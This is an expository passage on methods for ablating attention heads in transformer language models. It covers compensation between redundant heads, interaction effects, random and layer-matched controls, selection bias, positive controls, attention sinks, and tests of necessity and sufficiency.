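In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Zhe Wang (2026; not the Wang of the IOI study) used only the model's weights to look for groups of heads that work together. The method compares the directions each head writes to in the residual stream with the directions later heads read from, and groups heads with unusually strong connections.

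In GPT-2 small, one group of 30 heads contained the five clearest induction heads. Wang tested it with a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of the block. A model that can copy predicts the second block much better than the first, and the drop in average loss between them is the induction gain, which was 12.40 nats in the intact model. Wang replaced each head's output with its average over all prompts and positions and measured how much of the gain disappeared:

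| Model | Size of group | Five induction heads | Group without them | Whole group | Random heads, same number as the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
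| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

Ablating the heads that most clearly show the induction pattern together removes between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain. The highest figure, from GPT-Neo, is doubtful because removing 32 random heads from that model did about as much damage, and Wang treats the model as a caveat instead of evidence. Without GPT-Neo, the highest figure is 60.8%.

The very small effects in GPT-2 medium and large suggest that other heads can do the copying. These may be backups that become active only after the ablation, or a larger model may have more induction heads working all the time. Five heads are also a much smaller share of the 720 in GPT-2 large than of the 144 in GPT-2 small. Wang's experiment measures the loss of the whole behaviour, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

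In GPT-2 small, one group of heads shows both redundancy and dependence. Head 11 of layer 4, which attends to the previous token, ranks highest as a source of information for the induction heads. Ablating it alone destroyed only 1.9% of the gain, and ablating the 24 other non-induction heads in the group destroyed 13.5%. Ablating all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, far more than the 15.4% obtained by adding the two separate effects. This is the OR pattern, presumably because some of the 24 can provide the same information as the previous-token head.

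But the 25 heads and the five induction heads, taken as two sets, show the AND pattern. Their separate effects add up to 133.7%, compared with 94.7% for the whole group. This is expected if the induction heads depend on the others, since breaking the mechanism at either stage stops the copying. The effects of the parts can therefore add up to more or less than the effect of the whole, depending on how one divides the group.

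### Four heads in one layer

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, compared single and joint ablation in a 51-million-parameter model with 128 heads. The model trained on children's stories, some of which included a test where a sentence gives a secret code and the model has to repeat it after some other text. There are 512 possible codes, each a single token.

Xu selected four heads in the first layer because their outputs began to vary much more between prompts around the time the model learned the task. Zeroing them before the output projection had these effects on accuracy:

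| Heads zeroed | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 0.847 | −0.004 |

The single drops add up to 0.366, little more than half of the joint drop. Head 3 looks almost useless on its own. (A figure in the same paper gives rounded accuracies of about 0.96 and 0.20 for the normal and joint runs, which doesn't match the table but still shows a large drop.)

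General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the joint effect. Zeroing the four selected heads raised the model's loss on ordinary stories by 0.117, close to the 0.096 increase from zeroing the four control heads, but only zeroing the selected heads affected accuracy on the codes.

The four heads are all in the same layer, so they can't be repairing one another. The compensation must come from later layers or from the accuracy measure. Suppose the right code leads by 4 logits and each head contributes 1.5 of that lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 2.5, so the answer is still right. Removing all four turns the lead into a deficit of 2. Accuracy then shows an OR even though the effects on the logits are exactly additive. Measuring the logits in all six runs would show how much of the gap between 0.366 and 0.692 comes from the accuracy measure.

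The opposite pattern can also appear when the effect of ablation is measured by accuracy. Xu tested a 124-million-parameter model with a baseline accuracy of 16.1% on an induction task. Removing any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Removing those three and three others together lowered it by 15.3 points, almost to zero, but this was no more than the sum of the three separate losses.

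### Interactions inside a single-head effect

Even when a researcher ablates just one head, the result depends on what the rest of the model is doing. As the comparison of the two directions of counterfactual patching showed, the effect of ablating a head in the original run equals the effect of restoring its normal output in the counterfactual run plus an interaction with the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated all three for every head of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 IOI prompts and counterfactuals with three new names. The values below are in units of the logit difference:

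| Head | Role | Restored alone | Interaction | Ablated alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction | 0.020 | +1.062 | 1.082 |

The first name mover has the largest effect of all 144 heads when restored alone, but ranks only 12th when ablated, because the rest of the model compensates for most of its loss. The second name mover falls from 2nd place to 142nd, and ablating it improves performance. For the induction head, restoration rather than ablation understates its role. The head helps detect a repeated name, so restoring its output has almost no effect in a run where no name is repeated and the later steps lack the input they need.

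Because the negative interactions of the name movers don't identify what compensates, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all three name movers and measured the effect of each backup head again. The effect barely changed for three of the four backups that resemble name movers. Another backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 2 of layer 11 went from hurting performance to helping it, as did head 7 of layer 10, one of two "negative" name movers that normally favour the wrong name, whose effect changed from −1.25 to +0.27.

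These total effects under counterfactual patching don't show that the 2022 study misidentified the backups, because Wang and colleagues selected them by direct effect after a mean ablation. But heads labelled "backup" can respond quite differently when the head they are supposed to replace is removed.

### Interactions and the inserted value

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved the outputs of six heads gradually from their normal values to their counterfactual values. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as their proof suggests. If the later computation is linear between the two values, the interaction is zero at any distance.

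When we ablate two heads at once, both distances matter. Suppose each head outputs 4 and a later component multiplies the two outputs, much as attention multiplies a query by a key. Without ablation, the result is 16.

| Value inserted | Effect of ablating one head | Effect of ablating both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | −1 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| 0 | 16 | 16 | −16 |

Doubling the replacement value's distance from the normal value doubles the single effects but quadruples the interaction. The single effects nearly add up to the joint effect when the replacement value is 3, but the same component behaves like a perfect AND when it is 0.

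The inserted value affects both how important a head appears and how strongly it seems to depend on other heads. Zero ablation moves the output furthest when the head has a large constant output, while resampling moves it furthest when the average output is close to zero. This distance limits how large the interaction can be, but its actual size also depends on the direction of the change and the shape of the later computation.

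The split into a restored effect and an interaction requires a real counterfactual prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that mean ablation doesn't define these two quantities, because a mean is generally not the head's output on any prompt. The interaction between two ablated components, however, is defined for any inserted values. They measured it for pairs of the first four MLPs, rather than heads, using both mean ablation and counterfactual patching on another task, in which GPT-2 small completes a date range with a later year. Mean ablation of one MLP lowered the score by 0.374, of another by 0.517, and of both by 1.107, so the interaction was +0.216. With counterfactual patching it was +0.194. All six pairs of MLPs had interactions of the same sign under both methods, so these findings don't depend on whether one inserts a mean or a counterfactual value.

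Choosing a replacement close to the normal output keeps interactions small, but it also tests less of the mechanism. When the IOI counterfactual only swaps the two names, interactions almost disappear, but no induction head ranks among the top 26. When the counterfactual uses three new names, an induction head ranks second. A name swap leaves the repetition in place, so it can't show which heads are needed to detect it.

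### The cost of ablating sets

Joint ablation reveals redundancy that single ablations miss, but the number of possible sets grows very quickly with the number of heads. The effect of ablating a set equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every pair, triple and larger subset. Xu's four heads have 11 such interactions, and separating them would take 15 ablated runs per prompt. The five combinations in the table show that the interactions add up to 0.326 in accuracy, but they don't show which heads are responsible.

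GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone have about 67 million subsets. Testing every pair is feasible in a small model, but it would miss a backup that appears only when three particular heads are ablated.

Researchers can test far fewer sets of heads if they already have an idea of what the heads do. Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers together because they appeared to do the same job. Researchers can also ablate one important head and, with it still ablated, measure every other head again. In GPT-2 small this takes 143 more runs per prompt and shows which heads have become more or less important.

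Ablating more heads doesn't always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. Wang (2026) found a similar case in Pythia-160M, where ablating the whole group of heads did slightly less damage than ablating all of it except the induction heads. Ablating as many heads as possible therefore doesn't give an upper limit on how much they matter.

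### Distortion or fact

Self-repair is part of what the original model computes, so an exact ablation correctly includes it. The small effect that remains after compensation is the right measure for deciding whether to delete a head, because the model can work without that head as long as the others are there.

When other components compensate for an ablated head, the change in output does not show how much the head contributed to the original output. Similarly, if a hospital loses mains power and its backup generator starts, the lights stay on, even though the mains powered them before. Philosophers call such cases pre-emption. McGrath and colleagues raise the same problem for language models, asking whether to hold the original layer responsible or the components that would have replaced it. They suggest that theories of actual causation, which deal with what caused a particular event,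 might help.

One way to handle this compensation is to hold later components at their normal values and measure the head's direct effect. This works for a name mover, which writes its answer straight to the output, but not for an induction head in layer 5, which influences the answer through later heads.

Measuring the effect of restoring a head, without the interaction, has a similar drawback. In the IOI experiments, this measure ranked the name movers first but left eight of nine heads that detect the repeated name out of the top 26. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting interactions rather than correcting for them by default, because their size and sign indicate where a head's importance depends on the prompt or on other heads. To describe one head in a way that holds whatever the others do, researchers would have to control for every interaction, and only a search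 through all combinations could guarantee that.

Some apparent compensation comes more from the experiment than from the model. Zero ablation removes a head's constant output, which rescales the residual stream. If a head appears redundant only because of this rescaling, that is weak evidence that other heads share its function. Repeating the ablation with a mean or resampled value, and measuring a logit difference instead of a single logit, would help rule out this effect.

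Compensation also affects automated searches, which often remove the components with the smallest total effects first. McGrath and colleagues warn that these searches rely on a measure that doesn't fully reflect how the intact model works. The measure is still somewhat informative because compensation is usually incomplete, but a search that never restores a removed head can discard one member of a redundant pair and then classify the other as indispensable.

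## Metrics and controls for a causal claim

An exact ablation measures how a model's output changes when one head's output is set to a chosen value. Papers often claim more, for example that the head matters especially for one task or that it copies a name. These stronger claims require a metric that can detect the damage, comparisons with other heads and tasks, and prompts that were not used to choose the head.

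### Four claims about a head

Huang ranks claims about a head by strength. The two weakest need no intervention: the head's activity correlates with a behaviour, or someone can decode some information from its output. Above them come an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. An intervention effect can be real and still no larger than most heads would produce, so it helps to separate four claims that an ablation might support:

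| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The head affects the output | A hook that ablates the right head, and a change larger than rounding and sampling error |
| It affects this task more than other heads do | The same measurement on many comparable heads, using prompts that played no part in choosing this one |
| It affects this task more than other tasks | The same ablation on other tasks that the model can do |
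| It performs a particular computation | Tests of what information the head uses, where that information goes and what happens when it changes |

A head can meet the second standard but fail the third. If every task depends on the same first-layer head, that head will outrank most others on any task the researcher tests.

### Floor and ceiling effects

GPT-2 small solved none of the 200 addition problems that Huang gave it, and it got 99.5% of the 200 copying prompts right. No ablation could lower the accuracy on addition, whatever the head does. (The paper's confidence interval for that accuracy runs from 0.0% to 0.0%, because resampling 200 wrong answers can only produce wrong answers. A true accuracy of up to about 1.5% would be compatible with the result.)

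On the copying task, accuracy can fall, but it may not reflect a large loss of confidence. The mean log-probability of the right word was −0.83 nats, or a typical probability of 44%. The five heads that Huang selected lowered it by 0.412 nats on average, and a loss of that size would reduce 44% to about 29%. A word at 29% can easily remain the top choice when the remaining probability is spread over some 50,000 other tokens, so accuracy might not change.

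An ablation can change log-probability on both tasks. The mean on addition was already −7.44 nats, and an ablation can lower it further. The model couldn't add before the ablation, so a drop doesn't mean that it lost that ability. It might only have become less likely to write a number.

Log-probability also has no lower limit, so a few prompts can dominate an average. If an ablation cuts the right word's probability from 0.5 to one in a million on one prompt out of 100, that prompt adds 0.13 nats to the mean effect. Reporting the median as well, or the share of prompts on which the right word's probability fell, would reveal this.

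### Testing the top heads on new prompts

If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any effect on a task, and each measured effect contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the five largest measured effects will average about 0.11 nats. When the same five heads are measured on new prompts, their effects will average about zero.

Comparing the five heads with random sets on the original prompts doesn't solve the problem. They have the five largest effects on those prompts, so no other set of five can have a higher average effect. The comparison would give the lowest possible p-value even if none of the model's heads did anything.

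The same bias affects any ranking. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a paper on language model leaderboards, points out that sorting selects for favourable noise as well as ability. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found in simulations of randomised experiments that the bias was largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties. Near-ties are common among attention heads, because most heads have small effects on any one task.

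Huang avoided selection bias by splitting the copying prompts in half before measuring any head. Huang used the first 100 prompts to select heads 0, 7 and 10 of layer 0, head 3 of layer 1 and head 0 of layer 11, and the other 100 to estimate the mean effect, which was 0.412 nats (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474). The rankings of all 144 heads were almost identical in the two halves (rank correlation 0.974), so the bias was probably small here. Huang used only one split, and repeating the selection on several random splits would show how often the same five heads rank highest.

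The figure of 0.412 is an average over five separate ablations, so it doesn't show the effect of removing all five heads together.

Both halves of Huang's data also follow the same template, so the test covers new words but not new kinds of prompt. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* uses a harder test, selecting eight heads in Pythia-410M on strings of repeated symbols and then ablating them on a different task. In that task, the model is given 16 short reports and has to identify which of two states more of them support. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points from 77.2%, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points. Ablating eight heads selected on written reports lowered it by 15.2 points, so the heads found with symbols account for only some of the behaviour.

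### Building a random control

A control set should differ from the selected set only in which heads it contains. Huang's selected set has three heads in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11. A layer-matched control therefore takes three of the other nine heads in layer 0 and one of the other 11 in each of layers 1 and 11, which allows 84 × 11 × 11 = 10,164 sets. Huang randomly drew 1,000 of these, and another 1,000 sets of five from all 144 heads regardless of layer.

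Suppose that $k$ of the $B$ control sets have a mean effect at least as large as the selected set's. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

None of the 1,000 sets matched the selected heads in either comparison, so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001, for both. The calculation adds one to the numerator and denominator to count the selected set as a member of its own comparison group. This also prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws could justify.

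| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying accuracy | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Mean effect of the five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random sets | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Layer-matched sets | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Effect on copying minus effect on addition, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| The same difference for random sets | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |
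| p-value for that difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

Effects are in nats, and bracketed ranges cover the middle 90% of control sets. The random sets can include the selected heads. In GPT-2 small, the five selected heads account for about half of the random sets' mean of 0.029 nats, so a typical other head has an effect of about 0.015 nats.

These controls needed no extra runs, because Huang had already measured every head and could average the stored effects. Testing a claim about ablating several heads together requires a new ablated run for each control set, which tempts researchers to use only one control set.

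Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show why a single control set is unreliable. They studied a model that reads images and text, and selected sets of 100 heads that attend to the part of an image a question is about. In one experiment, they forced these heads to attend to a particular region and measured how far this moved the answer. The best selected set scored 0.17, but individual random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one of them could have made the selected heads look much better or much worse than random heads. None of the 12 selected sets clearly outperformed its controls.

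The number of draws also limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 control sets, it can't go below 1/21, or 0.048. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets and corrected for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, so 20 draws could not have given a significant result. For two of the sets, they drew 250 controls, which lowered the minimum to 0.004 before the correction and 0.048 after it.

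Matching control heads by layer matters because removing heads at different depths does different amounts of damage. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, zeroed two groups of heads in Gemma 4 12B and measured how closely the model's answers matched those of human participants on everyday reasoning problems. One group responded mainly to the content of a problem, such as whether it mentioned a painting or a mountain, and the other to its abstract structure, such as "north of" or "south of". Removing the content heads reduced the match with humans more than removing random heads did, while removing the structure heads reduced it less. However, the content heads tend to be in earlier layers, and the random heads came from anywhere in the rest of the model, so some of the difference between the groups may be due to depth.

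Control heads can be matched to the tested heads on more than their layer. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tests layer 3 heads that attend to the words settling an ambiguous word's meaning. Its controls are other layer 3 heads whose attention to those words does not grow as the model gets better at the task. Kadir and Sonntag also repeated their comparison with random heads that had a similar amount of attention on the image.

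### Effects on other tasks

Bair and colleagues define a task-specific head as one whose removal substantially harms one task and does very little harm to unrelated ones. Huang's heads don't clearly meet this standard in GPT-2 small. Their effect was 0.139 nats larger on copying than on addition, so ablating them must have lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.273 nats, two-thirds as much as for copying. About 77 of the 1,000 random sets had at least as large a difference between the tasks.

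Huang then ran the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, having decided beforehand to report the result whatever it was. The selected heads again had much larger effects on copying than either kind of control, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2 the heads passed the same test easily, so the result depends on the model.

Addition was a poor comparison for this purpose because GPT-2 small can't do it. A one-nat change may also not be comparable between copying and addition, where the log-probability starts at −7.44 and an answer can have several tokens. A better comparison would use several tasks that the model performs about as well as copying and, for each task, rank the selected heads against random sets of heads.

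Performance on the comparison task must also start high enough to fall. In a second experiment, Kadir and Sonntag blocked the selected heads' attention to the image, then subtracted the drop in performance on questions with an unrelated image from the drop on questions with the right one. But performance with the unrelated image hardly fell, presumably because the model could only guess, so the subtraction removed almost nothing. They therefore added questions that the model could answer from the text alone. Blocking attention to the text in heads chosen to cause general damage lowered performance on these questions by 0.23 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, so this comparison could detect general damage.

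### Null results and positive controls

If an ablation has no measurable effect, the head may be unimportant, other heads may compensate, or the experiment may not be able to detect the damage. A positive control, an ablation that should have an effect, tests the last possibility.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, reports a null result with a partial control of this kind. Kendiukhov ranked the 324 heads of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, by how well their attention matched a database of known gene regulation, and then zeroed the best-matching heads. The test measured how well the model could still identify the genes affected by suppressing another gene. The score is the chance that an affected gene ranks above an unaffected one, so random guessing would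 score 0.5.

| Heads zeroed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

None of the falls in the score from ablating top-ranked heads was statistically significant, but the fall from ablating random heads was, so ablating heads can lower this score. Kendiukhov also checked that the ablations changed the model's internal state. Ablating the top heads changed its raw outputs 23 times as much as ablating the same number of random heads.

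The random-head control is weaker than it looks. In the study's first round of ablations, only one of three random sets had a significant effect, though a set of 10 random heads in a later round also had a significant effect (p = 0.009 before correction for multiple tests). Zeroing all 18 heads in layer 14 changed the score by exactly zero, which is suspicious for a whole layer. The score without ablation, 0.704, is also the one that Kendiukhov reports for the attention weights in layer 13. If the ablation runs used those weights, nothing done in layer 14 could have affected the score, because information only flows forward through the layers. The best-matching heads tend to be in late layers, whereas random sets would include many early heads. So if the score does come from layer 13, ablating the top heads could change the model's final output a great deal while barely changing the score.

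Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control, meaning a case with known regulatory structure that the method recovers. For head ablation, a simpler positive control would be a head already known to matter for the chosen measure, preferably from the same layers as the heads under test. A null result also needs a confidence interval, because an estimate of 0 ± 0.01 nats rules out most interesting effects, while 0 ± 0.5 nats rules out very little.

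### Attention sinks

Some heads rank high in ablations even though they appear to bring no relevant information from the prompt. Attention-sink heads put most of their weight on the first token, so zeroing one mostly removes a constant. A common explanation for the sink is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so when no token is relevant, the weight goes to a token where it does no harm.

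Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with a different intervention in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They copied one head's attention pattern at a time from a model just after it learned a task into the same model just before. Many of the heads that most improved the prediction were attention sinks, especially early in training. A head that starts attending to the first token stops adding whatever it added before, and this may help the prediction without supplying any part of the answer.

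They discarded a head if its attention weight on the first token rose at every position between the two stages. Looking only for heads that already gave the first token their highest weight would have missed those still turning into sinks. Neither rule is sufficient for a finished model, because a useful head may attend to the first token most of the time and look something up only when the text requires it. It is safer to keep such heads in the results, mark them as sinks and check whether their effect persists under mean ablation.

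### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a head's normal output is necessary for a behaviour, given the rest of the model. To test sufficiency, a researcher runs the model on a prompt where the behaviour is absent and replaces the head's output with its output from a prompt where the behaviour is present. *How to use and interpret activation patching* stresses that neither result implies the other.

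One example is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Disrupting either one stops the completion, so both are necessary. If two random words replace the prompt, restoring the neuron's activation brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. The neuron still needs the head in a normal run, since the restored activation already includes the head's contribution. In GPT-2 small, the strongest name mover shows the opposite pattern to the copying head, because restoring it has a large effect but other components compensate for most of its loss.

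*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* compares prompts containing 50 Bs and 150 Cs with prompts containing 150 Bs and 50 Cs, and measures how much the model's preference between two answer words shifts. When all the Bs came first, zeroing a single head removed 90.6% of this shift, while zeroing random heads from the same layer removed 2%. Inserting the head's average output from the other kind of prompt reproduced the shift to within about 3%.

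The second result is harder to explain as general damage. Damaging a model can easily erase a difference between two kinds of prompt, but is unlikely to move the answer in the right direction by the right amount. Even so, the paper uses "necessity" and "sufficiency" only as names for these two tests. The rest of the model is still running, so the head isn't sufficient for the task on its own.

Passing both tests also doesn't show what the heads compute. In three of the four symbol orders tested, replacing what the selected heads wrote reproduced 85–92% of the shift, while replacing where they attended reproduced 12–35%. This suggests the heads matter mainly for the content they pass on. But with different answer words, ablating the same heads removed 77% of the shift for "yes" and "no" and only 38% for "cat" and "dog". The heads might help weigh the evidence, produce a particular answer word,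 or both, and the paper leaves this open.

Path patching can help identify the route by which a head affects the output. It lets a change in one component reach only one other component, while everything else receives normal values. Suppose ablating head A changes the output, and a later head B reads from A. All of A's effect may pass through B, or A may act on the output directly while B only strengthens the signal. Ordinary ablation of either head can give the same result in both cases, but blocking the direct route from A to the output would change the output only in the second.

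Huang does not claim that the five selected heads perform induction. Three of them are in layer 0, so they can't be the later head in the two-head induction mechanism, because that head needs an earlier attention layer. Huang also used only zero ablation, so some of the five heads' measured effect may come from removing a constant part of their output.

### From hook test to reported claim

A study of one or more heads could proceed as follows:

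1. Write down the claim, the task, the measure and the number of heads to select before looking at any effects.
2. Check that the hook changes only the intended head's slice before the output projection, and that removing it restores the normal output.
3. Run the model without ablation. If accuracy is near 0% or 100%, change the prompts or rely on log-probability or logit difference.
4. Rank the heads on one part of the prompts, then fix the selection.
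5. Ablate the selected heads on the remaining prompts with at least two inserted values, such as a mean and resampled outputs. Add zero if the claim is about deleting the heads. Ablate them together as well as one at a time.
6. Repeat the measurement, with the same inserted values, on several hundred random sets from the same layers, and compute the p-value.
7. Run the ablation on other tasks that the model can do, and check whether any selected head is an attention sink.
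8. If the effect is close to zero, run a positive control and look for redundant heads before calling the head unimportant.
9. To name a computation, restore the head's output on altered prompts and trace which later components use it.
10. Report the strongest claim that passed its own test, along with the inserted values, reference prompts, token positions and number of control sets. If the inserted values gave different answers, report each result and the question it answers.
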